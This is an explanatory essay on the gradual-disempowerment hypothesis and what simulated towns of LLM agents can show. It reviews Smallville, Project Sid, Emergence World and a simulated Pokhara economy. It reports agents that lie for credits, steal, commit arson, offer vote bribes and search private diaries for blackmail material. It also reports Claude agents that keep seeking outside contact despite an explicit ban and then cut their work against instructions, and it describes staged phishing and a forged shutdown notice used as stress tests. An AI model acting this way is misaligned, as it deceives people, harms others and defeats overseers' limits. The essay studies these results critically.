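# What small simulated societies of AI agents can show about gradual human disempowerment

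## Gradual disempowerment and the proposal to study it in simulated societies

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces the human participation that kept these systems responsive to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument at length. The process would involve whole countries over many years, so nobody can run an experiment on it directly. One suggestion is to put tens or hundreds of AI agents into a simulated town, let them talk, trade and vote, and watch what the group does.

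A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that has learned from text, produces text, and can be set up to choose actions. An agent is a program in which an LLM repeatedly observes, decides and acts through a set of tools (operations such as moving, buying or sending a message), usually with a stored memory. A simulation is a computer program that moves an invented situation forward in time under given rules. A toy agent society is a simulation, small enough to run in full, in which several agents interact under rules the experimenter wrote. The target is the real economy, polity or population that someone wants to draw a conclusion about, and extrapolation is drawing that conclusion from the simulation.

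### The argument

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, firms, governments and individuals replace people with machines because the machines do the work better or more cheaply, and people lose influence as a side effect. This could happen without deliberate misuse, a power-seeking AI system or a sudden jump in capabilities. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk deals instead with misuse or with a misaligned system that suddenly grabs power.

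Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and similar systems are at present "fairly aligned" with people, in that they broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting, striking and boycotting, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. If that dependence shrinks, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Drift in one system also aggravates drift in the others. If several drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

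Their argument rests mainly on the implicit dependence, which they concede is hard to see because no one has ever lived in a society without it. As historical evidence, they note that states have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide, but all still relied on human labour. This reliance left people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove these limits by replacing human labour.

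The economy is the clearest case. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so the people who do most of the work also largely decide, as consumers, what gets produced. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas gain by supplying it, and the buyer has money mainly because they can do useful work too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks like weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. If AI outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work, there may be no such tasks left to move on to. Wages would then stop being households' main source of income, and without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households would lose their influence as both consumers and workers.

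Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing, and GDP growth hides the change. In absolute disempowerment, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks wealthy.

States depend on people too. A government that lives off its citizens' work, and needs some of them as soldiers, has reasons to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once it can tax AI profits instead, it has little incentive to ensure citizens are represented. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this situation to rentier states, whose governments live off oil income. The comparison only partly fits. The paper's claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia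 and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for at least the last two, whose citizens are fairly well off and politically weak. Those two look more like cases of relative disempowerment than absolute.

Culture depends on people as makers and as audience. So far, songs, beliefs and customs have spread only where people took them up and passed them on, so they have been selected by human taste, for better or worse. AI now takes part in both roles, producing artistic work and acting as a companion that people talk to instead of one another.

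Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have trouble stopping any of this, because every system that might correct another is under the same pressure. A state could protect jobs, but firms that gain from replacing workers will spend part of the gain on influencing policy and public opinion. Friendlier rules then let them replace more workers, which gives them more money to spend on influence. AI also gives states new ways to shape what citizens think and do, which makes it harder for citizens to organise.

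They also give reasons to expect AI to be adopted quickly. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety standards and income taxes raise the cost of human labour but hardly affect the cost of AI. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, so the expectation is partly self-fulfilling.

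Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the risk. He argues that they leave out feedback that would slow it, above all conflict and organised resistance, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they explain why they doubt it. Their argument rests on incentives, though, and neither side has settled empirically how strongly people would push back against those incentives. The version of the paper for the ICML machine-learning conference has a more confident title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, but its abstract still states the conclusion as something that "could" happen.

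### The variables

This argument depends mainly on four quantities, and a simulation that contains none of them can't test it. The right-hand column of the table lists the minimum that a simulation would need. In that column, a "stand-in" is an agent that an experimenter uses to represent a person, rather than one studied as itself.

| Variable | Its part in the argument | What a simulation would need |
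| --- | --- | --- |
| Human share of income | People steer the economy as consumers mainly because they earn | People or stand-ins who earn wages in competition with AI workers, and someone who owns the AI and collects the rest |
| The state's need for taxpayers and soldiers | A government that needs its citizens has a reason to heed them | A government whose revenue and force can come from people or from machines |
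| Human part in cultural selection | Ideas and customs spread through human choices | A human audience distinct from the AI one |
| Speed of adoption | It decides how much time laws, workers and voters have to respond | Employers who can choose between human and AI labour as costs and abilities change |

The first of these already has a decent statistic, because national accounts record labour's share of income every year. No comparable statistic exists for the human role in cultural selection, and it is not obvious what one would count. If Jedlička is right, people's capacity to organise against the change also belongs on the list. A simulation could include that capacity only if some of its inhabitants had something to lose and a way to act together.

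### Douglas's proposal

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the argument, posted on the forum LessWrong a list of projects that others could work on, *Gradual disempowerment: Concrete research projects* (Douglas, 2025). Under the heading "Simulating entire civilizations", he wrote that researchers could now run experiments with hundreds of interacting agents. He argued that such experiments may reveal something about how large numbers of humans interact, and that interactions among many AI systems are likely to matter a great deal in their own right.

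His own interest was in culture: how far memes (ideas or phrases that spread by imitation) can travel through groups of AIs, and what selection pressures act on them. He also saw simulated societies as a test bed for cooperation and collective reasoning, and asked how good groups of AIs are at getting out of bad but fairly stable situations that no member can escape alone. He wanted tools that would make such experiments very easy to run. He thought they might be extremely important in the long term for understanding empirically how civilisations behave, and he regards that understanding as close to a precondition for a good outcome after AI matches human abilities.

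Douglas acknowledged that this research was at an early stage, writing that plausibly a lot of good work remained to be done "just in figuring out what work here would be useful". The item is a few short paragraphs in a long list, and he doesn't claim in it that a simulation could confirm the disempowerment hypothesis. Of the variables in the table above, the work he wanted covers only cultural selection, not income, taxes or armies. It would study memes passing from AI to AI with no human audience.

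Elsewhere in the post, Douglas notes that some people dismiss gradual disempowerment because they expect fundamentals such as property rights to hold and to protect human influence. He expects that by default they won't, and he complains that many attempts at modelling take them as axioms. A simulated town whose software makes theft impossible can't test this disagreement, because its designers have already assumed that property rights hold.

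### From Sugarscape to Minecraft

Social scientists simulated societies long before LLMs existed, using agents that followed a handful of hand-written rules. Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model is the classic early example. Sugarscape, published by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in 1996, was the first systematic use of the method as an artificial laboratory for social science. Its agents move about a grid looking for sugar, which they need to survive. Epstein and Axtell used rules of this kind to explore seasonal migration, inheritance and the formation of markets. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and explains that a "toy" model resembles the real system in a few qualitative respects but is not meant to reproduce its numbers. Its builders want the smallest set of assumptions that yields a surprising result.

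LLMs then replaced the hand-written rules. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced Smallville, a village in the style of The Sims whose 25 inhabitants all ran on the model then behind ChatGPT. A year later, Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) put between 10 and more than 1,000 agents into Minecraft, although its largest analysed run had 500 because the game server could not keep up beyond 1,000. Simulators have since grown to 10,000 agents (AgentSociety) and as many as 100,000 (GenSim). Despite their size, the world around the agents in such simulators is more a backdrop than a closed economy, according to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026). Shops, for example, have little need to balance their books. Two more recent towns of this kind are Emergence World and a simulated economy of the Nepali city of Pokhara.

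### The parts of a toy agent society

At each step of simulated time, a program gathers what an agent can currently perceive, adds some of the agent's stored memories, and sends this to an LLM as text. The LLM returns a description of an action, which the program carries out in the simulated world. The agent's next observation comes from the changed world. When researchers write that an agent "decided" to go to a party, they are describing this process. Park and colleagues warn that such wording is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency.

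Memory needs its own machinery, because an agent soon accumulates more than an LLM can usefully read at once. In Smallville each agent has a memory stream, a dated list of everything it has perceived, and the program picks entries from it by a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the LLM assigns when the entry is created (cleaning a room gets 2, asking someone out gets 8). Relevance is the similarity between the entry and the present situation, which the program computes from numerical representations of the two texts. The program rescales all three to between 0 and 1 and adds them with equal weight. Two or three times a simulated day, it asks the LLM to draw general conclusions from recent entries and stores these "reflections" as further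 memories. The equal weights and the 0.995 are design choices, and different ones could change what the simulated villagers talk about.

Each agent starts with a character description. In Smallville, this is one paragraph giving the agent's occupation, family and acquaintances. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes a student exercise on this framework, with the warning that a single word in a personality description can fundamentally change how an agent acts.

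Simulation tools limit what can happen in a simulated society. *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which the LLM receives summarised memories, stress levels and observations at every step, and returns actions from a set that includes consuming goods, placing orders, posting on a social network, moving and sleeping. An agent can go on strike only if the designers have given it a job and some way to refuse it.

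Designers also set the environment's rules. Smallville's server records each agent's location and activity, and shows each agent whatever lies within its visual range. An LLM decides how objects change, so a coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee" when an agent makes espresso. In one Project Sid experiment, 25 agents lived under a written constitution that told them to put about 20% of their possessions into a community chest at regular intervals. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes, and halfway through each 20-minute run the 25 voted on amendments. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the tax rate came down and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. When the experimenters froze the constitution, payments did not change. Altera had written the tax, the vote and the agent that administered the election before the run began. According to its report, the agents can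 work within existing institutions but can't show how democracy or money would arise from nothing, because their LLMs learned from human records.

The program can log every memory and line of dialogue, which no field study of people allows. Park and colleagues gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and another the news that he was running for mayor. After two simulated days they asked all 25 agents what they knew, and accepted a "yes" only if they could find the conversation in which the agent had heard it. Twelve agents besides the host had heard of the party, and five agents turned up. The number who knew of the candidacy had grown from one to eight. These figures come from a single run. To judge individual agents, Park and colleagues had 100 people rank interview answers by believability, and answers from the full design ranked above those that human crowdworkers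 had written in character. These rankings measure only how believable the answers seemed to observers, and Park and colleagues did not compare the village with a real one.

Other measures are looser. In its 500-agent run, Altera planted 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a joke religion, and counted an agent as a convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster". An agent that said "I don't believe in the Spaghetti Monster" would therefore have counted too. The count rose for two hours without levelling off.

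### The question

Xue and colleagues list three uses for the older rule-based models: to see whether a set of rules can produce some behaviour, to understand how a complex process works, and to compute forecasts of things like epidemics. Readers of toy agent societies want all of these, and advice on policy besides. So the question is when a result from a toy agent society supports a conclusion about a real economy or state, and it has to be asked separately for four kinds of claim:

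- An existence claim: something can happen under stated conditions.
- A mechanism claim: a particular cause produces an outcome, by particular steps.
- A trend claim: a change in the target will have a certain direction, speed or size.
- A policy claim: a given intervention would have a certain effect in the target.

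## Two simulated towns, their design and results

Two studies from 2026 simulated towns with some of the features of society that the disempowerment argument concerns. Emergence World has laws, votes, theft and death but no employers, while the simulated economy of Pokhara has wages, prices and 762 businesses but no politics. All the inhabitants of both towns are LLM agents, so none of them competes with a human for work.

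### The rules of Emergence World

Emergence AI, a New York company that develops AI agents, ran its town for 15 days of real time in spring 2026. The town has more than 40 locations, and its clock and weather follow New York's (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). The agents can read live news, search the internet and use more than 120 tools. Many tools work only in a particular place, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote and to the police station to file a complaint. The software enforces these limits whatever the LLM writes.

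Each agent starts with 3 ComputeCredits, the town's money. Its energy falls constantly, and it dies if its energy reaches 0%, so it needs credits to recharge. Agents earn credits at regular meetings, where they present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits to each other, or steal up to ten at a time.

Any agent can propose a new rule at the town hall. The constitution requires support from 70% of all agents, counting the proposer, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes. A background agent then carries out the decision, which may add an article to the constitution, create a new agent or delete an existing one.

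The agents' instructions both suggest crimes and discourage them. Every agent has a need called "influence", and its prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The prompt describes theft as illegal, risky and "not recommended". The arson tool comes with the advice to use it only if one's character is driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some of the ten roles encourage such acts more strongly. The conflict mediator is meant to create "productive conflict", with physical confrontation among the suggested means, and the intelligence specialist's role description includes the words "Take what you can". Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create genuine moral dilemmas. A crime count from this town therefore partly measures how each model resolves these conflicting instructions.

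The experiment consisted of five copies of the town with the same rules, starting conditions and ten roles. Four copies each used a single model for all ten agents (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini). The fifth copy mixed the four models, with three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

### Five outcomes

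The crime counts in this table come from Emergence AI's own post about the study, *Emergence World*. The other columns come from Akkil and colleagues.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes, company's count | New constitutional articles | Verified deceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
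| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The Claude agents began making laws on the first day, with a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues class approval above 85% as rubber-stamping. The voting rule may explain some of the agreement, though. A proposal passed automatically at its sixth vote, and the Claude agents cast 5.7 votes per proposal on average, so voting often ended before agents who might have objected could vote.

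In the Grok world, one agent punched another within hours of the start, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. All ten were dead in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes, cast no votes, and failed to do what they needed to survive, so all of them died within seven days. The Gemini world had by far the most crimes but no deaths. In these runs, a high crime count did not go with a high death rate, a distinction lost in press summaries that describe both as "collapse".

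Akkil and colleagues labeled each world by hand, and the labels only loosely match their criteria. They call the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", a label they define as applying only to towns whose population is intact. They call the mixed world "complexity", although fewer than half of its starting agents remained, which is their criterion for "collapse".

### Why the crime counts differ

News outlets repeated the company's numbers. For example, Desmarais's Euronews article *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* reported 352 crimes in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues count 237, including only successful punches, thefts and arsons. The company's post does not define what it counts as a crime.

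The most likely explanation is that the company also counted threats. The README in the project's code repository, also titled *Emergence World*, lists intimidation with arson and theft under the safety indicator. Failed attempts might also account for some of the gap of 115. The company doesn't seem to have explained the difference publicly, so this is a guess.

The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. One of the three violations that Akkil and colleagues count against an agent called Kade was a threat, which their definition excludes. They report 28 arsons by an agent called Flora in a table but 56 in a narrative passage. Their automatic classifier, which included attempts, lies and mere mentions of crimes, produced a count of 600 for the same world. The order of the worlds probably still holds because the differences between them are large, but the exact numbers shouldn't carry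 much weight.

### Lies in the town without crime

Agents could lie without using a special tool, so Akkil and colleagues looked for lies separately. They had an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds, then checked every action it flagged as deceptive against the database. Typically, in the cases they verified, an agent said it had no credits left and was about to shut down, and asked for a credit, when the ledger showed it still had some. They confirmed 39 deceptions, 18 of them in the Claude world, the most of any. They set aside another 11 flagged actions from that world, which were false claims that agents spread as part of an experiment they had declared among themselves.

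The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, so its crime count is a poor summary of how its agents behaved. The comparison between worlds is weaker than it looks, though, because all ten Claude agents lived for the full 15 days, whereas the Grok agents lived for about four. Per agent and day of life, the Claude and Grok worlds had about 0.12 and 0.10 verified deceptions, and with counts this small, that difference does not show which agents lied more often. A single false claim sent to five neighbours also counts as five, and the 29 flags in the Claude world amount to about six episodes. It is also unclear whether lying broke any rule. Akkil and colleagues list deception as a prohibited act in one place but elsewhere say it breaks no explicit rule, and the prompts and constitution they print do not ban it.

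The classifier was unreliable on its own. The audit confirmed only 12 of its 28 flags in the mixed world and five of its 16 in the Gemini world. For example, the classifier had marked an agent's complaint about a theft and an arson as a fabrication, although both events were in the log. The agents' talk of corruption also overstated how much took place. The Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could verify only two completed trades across all five worlds, one of which the recipient refunded, and no completed bribes.

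### What changed when the models lived together

The mixed world is the part of the study most relevant to economies in which many firms' AI systems interact. Akkil and colleagues compared each model's violation rate (the share of its actions that were violations) in the mixed world with its rate in the world that contained only that model.

| Model | Rate alone | Rate in the mixed world |
| --- | --- | --- |
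| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The paper calls this pattern normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the population around it. It attributes the tenfold fall among the Grok agents to the restraining influence of better-behaved neighbours. Crime among the Claude agents rose slightly from zero. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no crimes until day 10, after Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home and the shared library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from her twice. Those three acts, out of 8,168 actions, account for the whole increase.

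The Grok agents' improvement in the mixed world could also be explained by their roles, which changed along with their neighbours. In the all-Grok world, Grok agents held all ten roles, including the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, whose role description encourages it to "destabilize rivals". Both took part in that world's first fights. In the mixed world, Gemini agents held these two roles, and the three Grok agents were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Akkil and colleagues argue that model identity matters more than role, citing the risk researcher's rate of 0.07% on Claude and 3.6% on Grok. That is good evidence that models differ, but it doesn't show how much of the Grok agents' improvement came from their neighbours. A cleaner test would give those three agents the same roles in both worlds and compare only them.

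Violations in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that either the behaviour had saturated or the population had developed some restraint. The company's post briefly mentions a simpler possibility, that seven of the ten agents had died by then. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, had committed 216 of the 237 violations, so the curve depended heavily on what happened to them. According to the post, Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal.

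Akkil and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They ran each configuration several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but they report one representative run per world and make no statistical claims. They used "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions to save money, so flagship models might behave differently. They concede that their counts of crimes and votes are imperfect proxies for the social phenomena they are named after. They also warn that their measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is fragile because it covers only the survivors, ten at most. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group owns everything. They report 0.48 for the Claude world and 0.59 for the mixed one. But under the usual formula, the maximum is 0.67 with three survivors and 0.9 with ten, so the two figures aren't really on the same scale.

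### Eight more towns

On 29 June 2026 the company started a second round with newer models. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes this round in most detail. It had eight towns with the same ten characters. Seven ran on a single model each: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used a mix of them. Inc. Russia reports that most of the towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. Together the towns made more than 850,000 model calls.

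The experimenters left the agents alone for the first few days and then staged three attacks, delivered through the agents' inboxes and the town's noticeboard or other public places. On day 4 they began a phishing campaign that linked to a page promising free credits and offering ready-made code. On day 10 they sent a forged circular claiming that human lawmakers were about to shut down leading AI systems, including the town. On day 13 they set up a search tool that let anyone read the others' private diaries, and openly said that it came from a hack.

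Seven towns lasted long enough to face the phishing, and in each, some agents recognised it and warned the rest. Many agents then opened the links or ran the code anyway. In the Gemini town, one agent used the attacker's code to raise its own bank balance, and three days later it burned down the bank because it believed this would trigger an error and create new money. Another Gemini agent correctly identified the attack within minutes but later copied the attacker's style to get credits from its neighbours. Three Mistral agents saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

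Agents in every town reacted to the forged circular before checking it. The Gemini agents passed a constitutional amendment 78 minutes after the circular arrived and five more after that. They also voted to dissolve the town's bank. The DeepSeek agents took 2 hours and 45 minutes to find out that the law in the circular did not exist, and they published a correction. Over the next five days, agents in that town still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, 56 of them from the agent that had published the correction.

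The towns differed more clearly in their use of the diary tool. In the Gemini town, nine agents ran 185 searches, though one agent ran 140 of them. One Qwen agent said that integrity mattered more than information, then searched other agents' papers six times for secrets it could use for blackmail. In the GPT-5.5 town, no agent read another's notes.

Some results from the first round recurred. The Grok town again died out on day four, this time with a newer Grok model. Some agents that committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful acts a day when they lived only with their own model almost stopped when they lived with other models. This matches the fall in the first mixed world, although the Grok agents still committed more violent or illegal acts there than the others did. OpenAI's agents lasted much longer than before, with the GPT-5.5 agents still active on day 13, whereas the GPT-5-mini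 agents had died within a week. That may reflect a stronger model more than anything about OpenAI's models in general, since GPT-5-mini was a cheap one.

The Claude town changed most. While analysing their own economy, the agents concluded that they needed contact with people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. According to Inc. Russia, they kept pursuing this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the system prompt. When the experimenters finally cut off their outside contact, the agents took a collective "vow of silence" and exchanged about 81% fewer messages, although their instructions were to keep working. The Claude town had been the orderly one in the first round, and it might still have looked orderly if judged only by its crime count.

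All eight towns also developed their own slang. In each, one agent began using a phrase and the others picked it up within days, which is the kind of spread Douglas wanted to study. The Mistral agents said "the ledger remembers who" 4,927 times, as a warning that wrongdoers would eventually face consequences.

The follow-up had only one run per town, and its researchers warn that it can show that such behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur. The company concludes that safety has to be built into the software around the agents and can't be left to their judgement. The company also sells corporate AI services based on that idea, as Qubit points out, though it has published the data for others to check.

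### Pokhara, a town that keeps accounts

Gradual disempowerment is mostly about who earns and who owns, rather than about theft or arson. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a town where earnings and ownership can be tracked exactly. The town has 100 agents on a real map of Lakeside, the tourist quarter of Pokhara, with 762 places of business and 3,981 priced menu items. Each agent has a wallet and a bank account, sees what lies within 80 metres, and chooses among 19 actions such as moving, starting a shift, buying food, setting a price or inviting someone to talk. Some agents own a business and can set its prices and pay its wages.

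Money enters the town only through an account for tourist spending and leaves only through a government account, and the program records both. The rest stays with agents and businesses. In every run they used, Regmi and colleagues checked that each agent's change in wealth equalled the sum of its transactions, to the rupee. This matters because in many simulated economies a programming error can create or destroy money, and an experimenter may mistake the result for the agents' behaviour.

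The researchers started 98 runs and accepted 91. Six of the rejected runs used a model from Mistral that crashed the system almost at once. They excluded the seventh because only 56 tourists arrived, just under the minimum of 56.5 they had fixed in advance. They had planned 30 runs per condition but managed nine, because they switched to running the models on their own hardware and preferred longer runs to more of them. To compensate, they compared runs that shared a random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance events, or compared agents within a single run.

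### More tourists, same wages

In the main experiment, Regmi and colleagues set tourist arrivals at 0.5, 2 or 6 per simulated hour and held the rate steady for two simulated weeks. This table compares the lowest and highest rates, with amounts in Nepali rupees.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
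| Revenue per trading business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Wages as a share of revenue | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Revenue rose 4.62-fold because 1.50 times as many businesses traded and their average revenue was 3.07 times as high. Wages hardly changed, and the small difference is well within chance. The wage share therefore fell only because revenue grew, and it was 0.45 at the middle arrival rate. Prices didn't respond to the arrival rate either, as agents changed the price of about 0.3% of menu items at every rate.

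The paper's abstract calls this 12-fold range a "shock", which is confusing because Regmi and colleagues also ran a separate shock condition, in which the arrival rate jumped from low to high for 60 simulated hours and then fell back. The revenue and wage figures above don't come from that condition.

A falling wage share during a boom looks like a fall in the human share of income, the first variable in the disempowerment argument. The cause here is different, because no machine replaced anybody and the wage bill stayed the same size. Regmi and colleagues say that gains in this economy concentrate at firms and go to owners, but their data make the second claim doubtful. The Gini coefficient among the agents stayed at 0.67 across the whole range, and the typical agent's wealth barely changed. If owners had collected the extra money, inequality between agents should have risen. The money seems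 to have accumulated in business accounts without benefiting anyone.

It is unclear why the businesses didn't raise wages or prices. In a typical run, agents made about 28,000 tool calls, and about 18 of them set a price. Regmi and colleagues note that the starting menus were sticky by construction, and that they haven't separated this from the agents' reluctance to use the option. They suggest a test they did not run: remind owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, and see whether the extra revenue then reaches workers. There may also be a simpler reason, which is that most of the businesses that traded had no one in charge to give a raise. If each owner has one business, as the description suggests, at most 100 of the 762 businesses had an agent who could make decisions, while 458 businesses traded at the high arrival rate.

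### Cash that nobody spent

Regmi and colleagues also tested giving money directly to households. One day into a run, they gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of the 100 agents, chosen at random, and compared them with the other 80 in the same run. Almost 13 simulated days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money and had spent 3.3%, based on the wealth gap between the groups. Based on purchases, they had spent an average of 200 rupees more than the others, or 4.0% of the gift. Neither estimate of spending is statistically distinguishable from zero.

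Economists call this share the marginal propensity to consume, and Regmi and colleagues put it at 20 to 50% for human households. The gap between the agents and people is large, but some of it comes from the set-up. The best-known human estimates, from the American tax rebates of 2001, cover about three months of spending, compared with 13 days here. Food is also the only purchase that Regmi and colleagues name among the agents' actions. A family with a windfall might fix the roof or pay a school fee, and these agents could do neither. The agents may be poor stand-ins for human consumers partly because there was little to buy in the town.

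### Wealth that moved slowly

After two simulated weeks, the richest agents were almost exactly the ones who had started out richest. Regmi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.964 between starting and final wealth, where 1 means every agent kept its place in the wealth order and about 0 means the order became random. Only 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the distribution, compared with the 80% that a random reshuffle would have moved.

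They then ran the same town for longer. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks, by which time 45% of agents had changed fifths, and to 0.752 after 26 weeks. Inequality also eased: the Gini coefficient was 0.672 after two weeks and 0.643 after 26, although it rose slightly at first. Most studies of this kind stop at two weeks, when the distribution would have looked fixed.

The two-week figure comes from nine runs, the 12-week figure from four, and the 26-week figure from one. The decline in persistence is still fairly convincing, because every 12-week run showed less persistence than every two-week run, but its exact pace after 12 weeks is unknown.

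### Changing the model, deleting the memory

Finally, Regmi and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time. In nine matched pairs of runs, they replaced the usual model, Qwen3.8-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Every outcome they compared changed. Median wealth fell by 22.9%, the share of agents who changed fifths rose by 62.4%, and failures of economic actions more than doubled. Each difference was in the same direction in all nine pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.0039 (2/2⁹), the smallest that nine pairs allow.

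Part of this may be due to technical failures. More than a quarter of the calls to gpt-oss-20b ended because the model hit its output limit, against 15% for Qwen, and Regmi and colleagues had to repair several faults before it worked at all. An agent that often fails to complete a purchase or a shift will end up poorer, whatever its economic preferences. Even so, the result is hard to read as a fact about economies, since using a different model produced a different economy.

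Regmi and colleagues removed the tools for writing, searching and reflecting on memories in six matched pairs, and detected no change in inequality, median wealth or persistence. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, so the test could detect an effect only if it pointed the same way in every pair. They claim only to have found no effect, which is weaker than showing that there is none. A placebo test that changed only the arrangement of agents and places also shifted two of its eight outcomes at p = 0.031, so a single result at that level means little. Comparisons like these are a first step toward a robustness audit, a systematic check of whether a result holds up under changes that shouldn't matter.

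The agents' attempts to start conversations almost always failed, which affects how to read all the other findings. Invitations to talk failed 97.2% of the time with Qwen and 94.8% with gpt-oss-20b, and attempts to accept one failed every time. The usual reason was a cap on simultaneous conversations that Regmi and colleagues had built into the platform. The agents kept sending invitations and showed no sign of learning from thousands of identical error messages. So the workers in the simulated Pokhara could hardly ever have talked to each other about their wages, which stayed flat while their employers' revenue more than quadrupled.

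## Whether the agents represent people or AI systems

The Pokhara agents kept almost all of the 5,000 rupees they received. This is probably wrong as a finding about human households, but it may well be right about LLM agents in a town with little to buy. How well the agents imitate people matters only if they are treated as stand-ins for people. If the subject is LLM agents themselves, the behavior is real, because an LLM did leave the money unspent and only the money and the town were artificial.

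### Experiment and simulation

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, made a similar distinction in 2002. He argued that the same material causes operate in an experiment and in the system it is used to study, whereas a simulation resembles that system only in form. An engineer who tows a model ship through a tank to learn about ships is experimenting, because real ships also move through water. A physicist who uses ripples in the same tank to learn about light is simulating, because light isn't made of water. The physicist therefore needs a separate reason to think that ripples and light obey similar equations.

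Mary Morgan, a historian of economics, argued in 2005 that a model can surprise the person who built it, but an experiment can also confound its designer by producing behaviour that the designer's theory can't explain. LLMs complicate this distinction a little because nobody wrote the rules they act by. A town of LLM agents can therefore confound a theory about LLM agents, but not a theory about people, because it contains no people.

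A simulation of gradual disempowerment needs agents to represent both people and AI systems. Part of the hypothesis concerns what AI systems do when firms and governments hand them work, and a simulation can use actual AI systems for this part. The other part concerns what people do as their wages and votes lose influence, including whether they notice, strike, boycott, or elect someone who taxes the AI systems. A simulation has to use stand-ins for these people. If every agent runs on the same LLM, the displaced worker and the system that displaced them are the same model with different prompts. They will then behave alike in ways that real workers and AI systems might not, and the experimenter can't easily tell how much this similarity affects the outcome.

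### How well LLMs imitate individuals

Researchers use AI agents as stand-ins for people because field experiments on whole societies are often impossible. Xue and colleagues point out that such experiments cost too much, may break the law and can harm the people in them. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for simulation in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They want simulated data that researchers can use as if they came from human participants.

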